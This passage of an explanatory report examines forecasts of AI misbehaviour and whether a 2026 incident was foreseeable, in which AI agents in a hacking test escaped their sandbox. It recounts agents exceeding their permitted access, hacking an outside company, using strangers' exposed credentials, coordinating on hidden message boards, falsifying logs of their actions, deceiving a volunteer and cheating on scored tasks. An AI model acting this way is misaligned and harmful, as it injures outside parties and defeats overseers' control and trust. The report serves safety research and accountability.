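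But a simulated session can look realistic and still be inaccurate about unusual actions. The simulating model relies heavily on the original session, and Williams and colleagues note that this helps less when the new agent takes a very different path, yet those are the sessions a tester most wants to see. A simulated version of the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July would probably have replied convincingly, but it might not have contained the unreported flaw they found in the real one.

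The forecasts have a mixed record. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4, that nearly all of this misbehaviour would be minor, and that the rate of severe cases would be 0.01% for both models. For Sol, the predicted rise in severe cases matched what OpenAI saw in real use by its staff. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, but some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using a near-final version of Sol, so the forecast drew partly on use that had already begun.

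OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

There are two further reasons not to carry the chat results over to agents. First, changes in what users asked for caused little of the forecasting error in chat, but people used the models in the study for much the same things. A model that can work alone for days will get jobs that nobody gave its predecessor, so old sessions will not contain them. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden jump in capabilities. Second, replaying one agent's session does not show what hundreds of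 agents will do when they can exchange messages.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. In these tests, any tool that would change an account returns a made-up response in the correct format instead. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. By the rule of three, a batch of 100 with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Nubank uses the simulation as a screen and still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

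### Forecasting the worst case

For some harms, such as help with making a chemical weapon, even a single failure may be unacceptable. A test of a thousand requests will almost certainly miss the worst case among billions, so testers have to extrapolate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's replies to the same request vary. A request it refuses once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. If researchers can read the probabilities the model assigns to each word, they can calculate how likely each request is to get a particular harmful answer, even if no such answer appears in testing.

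They call this chance $p$ the elicitation probability, and turn it into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest score among $n$ requests should often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

$$\psi_{\max}(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release. On this line, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the hypothetical example below, the tester has measured the first two rows and the factor is 1.5.

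| Number of requests | $-\ln p$ of the riskiest | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

The forecast is that at least one in 100,000 requests will get a harmful answer after a few dozen tries, even though nothing went wrong in this test and its riskiest request looks fairly safe.

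Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This is an advantage because underestimates are the dangerous errors. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

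They also tested misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by asking a model multiple-choice questions under many different standing instructions. The average forecast error was only 5 percentage points. They note that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in a more open-ended situation.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. Counting every harmful answer normally takes thousands of samples per request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer in 200 of 500 samples, and each of those answers is 4,000 times less likely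 from the real model, the real rate is

$$\frac{200}{500} \times \frac{1}{4000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the direct method. The study also shows that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Harmless-looking changes in wording could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

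Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst case among requests they had set aside, and the predictions were close. But the test was easy, because they had made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the rewordings at random, so the two sets mostly contained versions of the same requests. The set they predicted was also only slightly more than twice as large as the one they predicted from.

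Extrapolation has done worse on messages that real people wrote. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones and colleagues' method to toxic prompts from WildChat, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the set they were predicting was only about eight times the size of the test.

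Schwarzer and Niekum trace such failures to two assumptions: that the line stays straight beyond the test, which is false for many common statistical distributions, and that the test contains the riskiest kinds of request. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the attacks are missing from the test, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and drawing it differently would not help. Jones and colleagues had assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same source, but this example shows that the forecast can fail even when they do, if the dangerous kind is rare enough.

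Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line, which cut the forecast's squared error about threefold on toxic WildChat prompts. Their models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, since a model might learn to delay an offensive word rather than avoid it.

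Extending these methods to long agent tasks will be difficult. A harmful outcome may depend on hundreds of actions, so researchers have no single sentence whose probability they can measure. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but have not tested it. The formula multiplies together a separate correction for each turn. Over hundreds of steps, the product would probably vary so much between runs that a few runs would determine the estimate.

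## Were these outcomes foreseeable?

Statistical forecasts of agents' misbehaviour are new, but people have been predicting in words for decades that AI systems would cheat and overreach. Someone who calls the incidents of 2026 foreseeable may be claiming any of three things:

- AI agents would sooner or later cheat on their tasks and break into systems they had no right to enter.
- OpenAI's own agents were about to do this in the summer of 2026.
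- Hundreds of agents would work together in July 2026 to attack an outside company.

People have long made the general prediction in writing. There is also fairly strong evidence about OpenAI's agents, but almost none that anyone expected the attack in the form it took.

### Predictions since 2008

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an advanced system with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. His example was a chess-playing robot which, without special precautions, would "try to break into other machines". In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, because access and resources help with nearly everything.

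Work on reward hacking was more practical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed it among the field's main problems and gave the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. That December, OpenAI published a real example, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cites this work and calls reward hacking a long-standing problem.

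The closest precedent, also from OpenAI, came in September 2024. During a test of its o1-preview model, a fault stopped one of the capture-the-flag hacking exercises from starting. The model explored the test network, gained access to the system that ran the exercises and got the flag from there. OpenAI considered this harmless, but wrote that it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". So 22 months before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent in a capture-the-flag test had already turned to the surrounding infrastructure when it could not do its task as intended.

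Warnings became more specific in 2025. In April, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said in a press interview that an AI worker might hack its employer's software-building system while completing a task. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. In December, OpenAI said that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and that it was planning as if each new model might reach its "High" level of cyber ability.

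### Predictions that missed

A list of successful predictions is misleading if it leaves out the failed ones. Omohundro gave no date, and a prediction with no date can hardly be proved wrong. Someone who had read his paper and forecast every January from 2009 that an AI agent would attack an outside company that year would have been wrong 17 times before being right in 2026.

Omohundro's theory also only partly fits the attack. The agents sought access and resources, as it predicts, but several agreed to experiments that ended their own runs early. An agent that expects to score nothing has little reason to preserve itself, so the theory can explain their agreement in hindsight, but few readers in 2008 would have predicted it.

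Sceptics have a mixed record too. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI would have no urge to dominate, because it had not evolved an instinct to survive. The agents in July showed little sign of such an instinct, but they still broke into a company in an attempt to improve their scores.

Some warnings predicted more harm than was later observed. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and disinformation. It released the model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

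*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecast progress in coding too early and in hacking too late. It predicted that by mid-2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best published scores that August were about 75%. Kokotajlo and colleagues later estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as they had forecast. The scenario also described a company discovering in January 2027 that its model could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months before that date, although there is no sign that they copied themselves.

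OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol also served as a forecast, but it gave readers no reason to expect what happened two days later.

Forecasters have therefore predicted the kind of behaviour much better than its timing. A developer in early 2026 had strong reason to design its tests for agents that would cheat and look for ways out of the test environment, but far less reason to expect trouble in July specifically, unless its own agents' behaviour suggested it.

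### What OpenAI's agents did before July

They did. The table follows the timeline OpenAI reconstructed after the attack and separates what the agents did from what staff noticed at the time. Every event in the table happened in training or internal testing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff noticed then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent given an accidentally impossible training task tried to break into the service that supplied software packages, and failed | Apparently nothing |
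| 12–13 May | Another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file, and more agents found such notes and added their own | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service without permission | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test took administrator control of the service | An alert led responders to the test and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
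| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service unavailable | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed after repairs | Leaders in charge of incident response did not know how significant the message board was |

Despite OpenAI's repairs to the software, agents were on the internet again soon after midnight on 8 July, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. OpenAI's internal research model had been trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available. It had probably learned to look for such channels, and repairing the package service could not undo that learning.

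Agents had turned to Hugging Face before the July attack. On 13 May, an agent searched the platform for a missing file because it reasoned that its task might have come from there. On 26 May, agents created pages on the platform using login credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but it shows that agents short of material had already thought of Hugging Face and were willing to use other people's accounts.

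By 5 July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents in this test would try to escape again. Harm to an outside company was less certain, but it was a serious possibility for agents that had already reached the internet.

It is less clear that any one person at OpenAI could have seen this. One team saw the internet access in May, on-call staff saw the message board in June, and the people who decided to restart the tests apparently knew too little about either. OpenAI may have pieced together some of the May events only afterwards. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected, which suggests nobody handling the matter at OpenAI yet suspected its agents.

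Agents' use of a German wiki as a message board, which OpenAI disclosed only in September, may have been another sign. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, it also came before the attack. The blog is a weak source for the date, but the date matters less than whether anyone at OpenAI knew of the posts before July.

In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog summary, it uses the stronger "should have", acknowledging that an earlier response was called for and not just possible. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's failure to pass these signals up the company its worst mistake.

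### Did anyone expect it to look like this?

Ajeya Cotra had studied AI risk for years and joined the investigation already knowing that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Cotra still got five important things wrong, and listed them in the post for Planned Obsolescence:

- **Scale.** Cotra expected a few separate escapes, or one agent with several helpers, and not hundreds of agents working together.
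- **Communication.** Cotra thought reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled. There were several message boards, including one that agents had set up five hours before the main one, and agents also left messages in at least two places on the open internet.
- **Motive.** Cotra assumed the agents wanted answers, when most wanted to know how the scorer worked.
- **Sacrifice.** Agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group, and many helped with no benefit to themselves.
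- **Disguise.** Agents made great efforts to falsify the record of their actions.

This is strong evidence that the form of the attack was hard to foresee. An expert who already knew the outcome still could not work out how it happened, and someone without that knowledge would have found it much harder. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that when the agent that created the board ran low on computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a successor that had more. None of the predictions described above included such a handover.

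Cotra also made a testable forecast in late August 2026, writing that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, by the end of February 2027. The forecast is only about ability, but Cotra thinks another jump like the one seen in July could make agents inclined to try.

AISI was also surprised by the "extent and severity" of what its agents did to real people, but its account contains some evidence that it could have foreseen the outcome. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew of the precaution that this test lacked. In its guidance on sandboxes, AISI also recommends fitting the containment to the design of the test. Its agents' activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had announced that agents in a cybersecurity test had attacked an outside company. Four days is not long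 for a public body to review its experiments, but the general risk was already in the news. The main thing AISI failed to anticipate was its agents' method of inventing people and using them to deceive a volunteer.

Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, writing that "everything is going as predicted". He was referring to OpenAI's long-running internal model, which had got out of its sandbox to post a result, not to the attack on Hugging Face. He called the episode both a total victory and a total defeat for LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long warned about AI, because they had been right but it had happened anyway. He also predicted that smarter models would find many more ways out of sandboxes after developers had closed the current ones. OpenAI's agents had just done so, within about a day of the tests resuming.

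Mowshowitz and Cotra are mostly talking about different things. Mowshowitz expected agents to pursue their goals past the limits people set, and the written record supports this. Cotra was surprised by how many agents there were, how they organised themselves and what goals they had. Some of this surprised Mowshowitz too. Platformer quotes him as saying, in response to the investigators' report, that LessWrong's readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose", partly because the humans would have seemed too blind. Even people who had long expected agents to behave badly had apparently expected their supervisors to do better.

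### Knowing how it turned out

Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew anything about, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Another group, told that the British had won but asked to judge from the account alone, gave it 57%. A third group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who were not told the result. Everyone had read the same account, so the difference came from what Fischhoff had told them.

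In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight bias affects judgments of blame. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and 24% thought the flood likely enough to justify the cost. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and that the flood had happened. In that group, 57% thought the flood had been so likely that the city was negligent. A warning about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

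Like the second group, anyone reading OpenAI's timeline now knows the outcome. The note of 12 May was a request for a missing protein file, and it looks sinister now because readers know that 700 agents attacked a company in July. The on-call staff in June are among the few people known to have judged a large part of the evidence without knowing the outcome, and they thought the test could continue. Their decision was wrong, but it is evidence that the danger was less obvious then than it looks now.

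Gradual change can have the opposite effect and make a serious sign look ordinary. Mowshowitz suggests imagining what limits someone in 2016 would have demanded on hearing that AI systems in 2026 would constantly try to get out of their sandboxes, while monitors caught the serious attempts. People who had watched agents probe their surroundings for months may have stopped seeing it as a reason to act. A fair judgement has to correct both for what readers know now and for how used to this behaviour the staff may have been in June.

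### How many alerts came to nothing?

A warning sign is only useful if it appears more often before a disaster than at other times. If every test produces the same alert, the alert gives no information about which one is dangerous. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds of an attack after the sign} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{attack coming})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no attack coming})}.$$

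Suppose that one large test in 1,000 leads to an attack on an outsider, and that the network alarm goes off in 90% of those tests and in 5% of harmless ones. An alarm then raises the odds of an attack 18-fold, but the chance of one is still only about 1.8%. Staff who see alarms every week will learn to expect them to be false.

The responders then investigate the alarm and find agents passing messages to one another. If this happens in half of the dangerous tests but only one harmless test in 1,000, the chance of an attack rises to about 90%. If it happens in one harmless test in ten, the chance is only about 8%. (Both figures assume that the alarm and the messages are otherwise unrelated.) The same discovery could therefore have been strong or fairly weak evidence of an attack, depending on how common message boards had become in harmless tests.

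The real figures do not seem to be public. To produce them, OpenAI would have to count how often agents scanned its network, left each other messages or reached the internet during those months, and how often nothing followed. OpenAI researchers told METR's team that the models involved had tended to set up such message boards since at least May. A board would therefore have been weaker evidence about any single test, though it was more worrying as evidence about the models because the behaviour had become a habit.

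The nearest published figures come from OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's coding agents, which produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and no genuine alerts at the highest level. The monitor and the work were different, but the figures show how many lesser alerts can occur without the worst outcome. If someone had called for a halt over the May events on 26 May, more than six weeks would have passed with no known serious harm to an outsider, and colleagues might well have concluded that the alarm was exaggerated.

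But some signs were less ambiguous than others. The administrator-level break-in that responders found on 5 July was much more serious than a scan or a note, and almost certainly rarer. Restarting the tests two days later is the decision in the timeline that is hardest to defend by arguing that alerts are common.

OpenAI is writing rules that will require staff to escalate signs such as unauthorised coordination between agents, with a set response for each level of severity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly. Both changes will cause more unnecessary interruptions. Recording these would give OpenAI a count of false alarms, which is missing for the spring.

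An investigator could also test foresight more fairly by giving security engineers several real timelines of alerts, most of which led to no incident, with names and dates removed and each timeline ending before the outcome. If most of the engineers would have stopped the tests in OpenAI's timeline but not in the others, the danger was visible at the time. Engineers who did not recognise the case would be hard to find, but their answers would be better evidence than those of people who read only the timeline that ended badly.

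### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. It notes that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that the company told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

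No court has yet tested these allegations, and at least one differs from OpenAI's account. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In the technical report, OpenAI states that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it informed Hugging Face the next day. The figure of 80 also needs dates, because only losses of control before July would show that OpenAI had been warned before this attack.

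*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against unfair business practices, repayment of money lost by people and organisations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be much larger if the court counted each person misled by a false statement. Either way, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

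### What the law means by foreseeable

Foreseeability is best known from negligence, the law of harm caused by carelessness. A person suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Courts use foreseeability to help decide whether there was a duty, what precautions were reasonable, and which consequences the defendant must pay for.

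A defendant can be liable without having predicted the exact event. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child being burned by a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), California's Supreme Court similarly explained that judges deciding whether a duty exists consider a general category of careless conduct and the kind of harm it is likely to cause.

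Foreseeability then depends largely on how broadly one describes the harm. By 2026 at the latest, it was foreseeable that agents in a poorly contained hacking test might break into somebody's computers, but not that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack Hugging Face to learn about a scorer that was not there. Under the rule in *Hughes*, a court would lean towards the broad description, so what surprised Cotra would give OpenAI little defence in a negligence case.

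A small probability can also be enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. In the hypothetical example, the bare alarm left a 1.8% chance of an attack. If an attack would do $10 million of damage, the expected loss is about $180,000, and a careful company would stop the test if stopping cost less than that. An event can therefore be very unlikely and still be one that the company should have guarded against. Courts rarely have numbers this neat, and Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment suggests that a jury which knows about the attack will put $P$ too high.

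It also would not matter much that the warnings reached different teams. The law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company, so OpenAI could not rely only on its leaders not knowing about the message board.

California is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community, rather than for negligence. The claim that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its tests depends mainly on whether its statements were likely to deceive, not on whether it could foresee an attack. For the nuisance claim, what OpenAI actually knew may matter. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court looked for evidence that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard. If the court took the same approach here,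 evidence that OpenAI ignored the hazard would help the state more than evidence that it missed it. OpenAI's timeline suggests that it missed the hazard for most of May but came closer to ignoring it on 27 June, when staff looked at the message board and let the test run.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a formal answer to the suit as of early December 2026. In a statement that Smalley quotes, a spokesperson listed the steps the company had taken since July, including its technical report and the independent one, and complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That supports the state's case on foreseeability, because a careful laboratory would prepare for a problem that every laboratory had identified, though the complaint may be fair as an objection to whom the state chose to sue.

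Following common practice is not a complete defence to a negligence claim. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had received weather reports on working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before California filed its case. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies' agents have caused many other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these allegations are right, the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Whatever a court decides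 about the events of July, any developer that runs hacking tests now has the attack on Hugging Face as a warning, and will find it very hard to argue that another such attack was unforeseeable.
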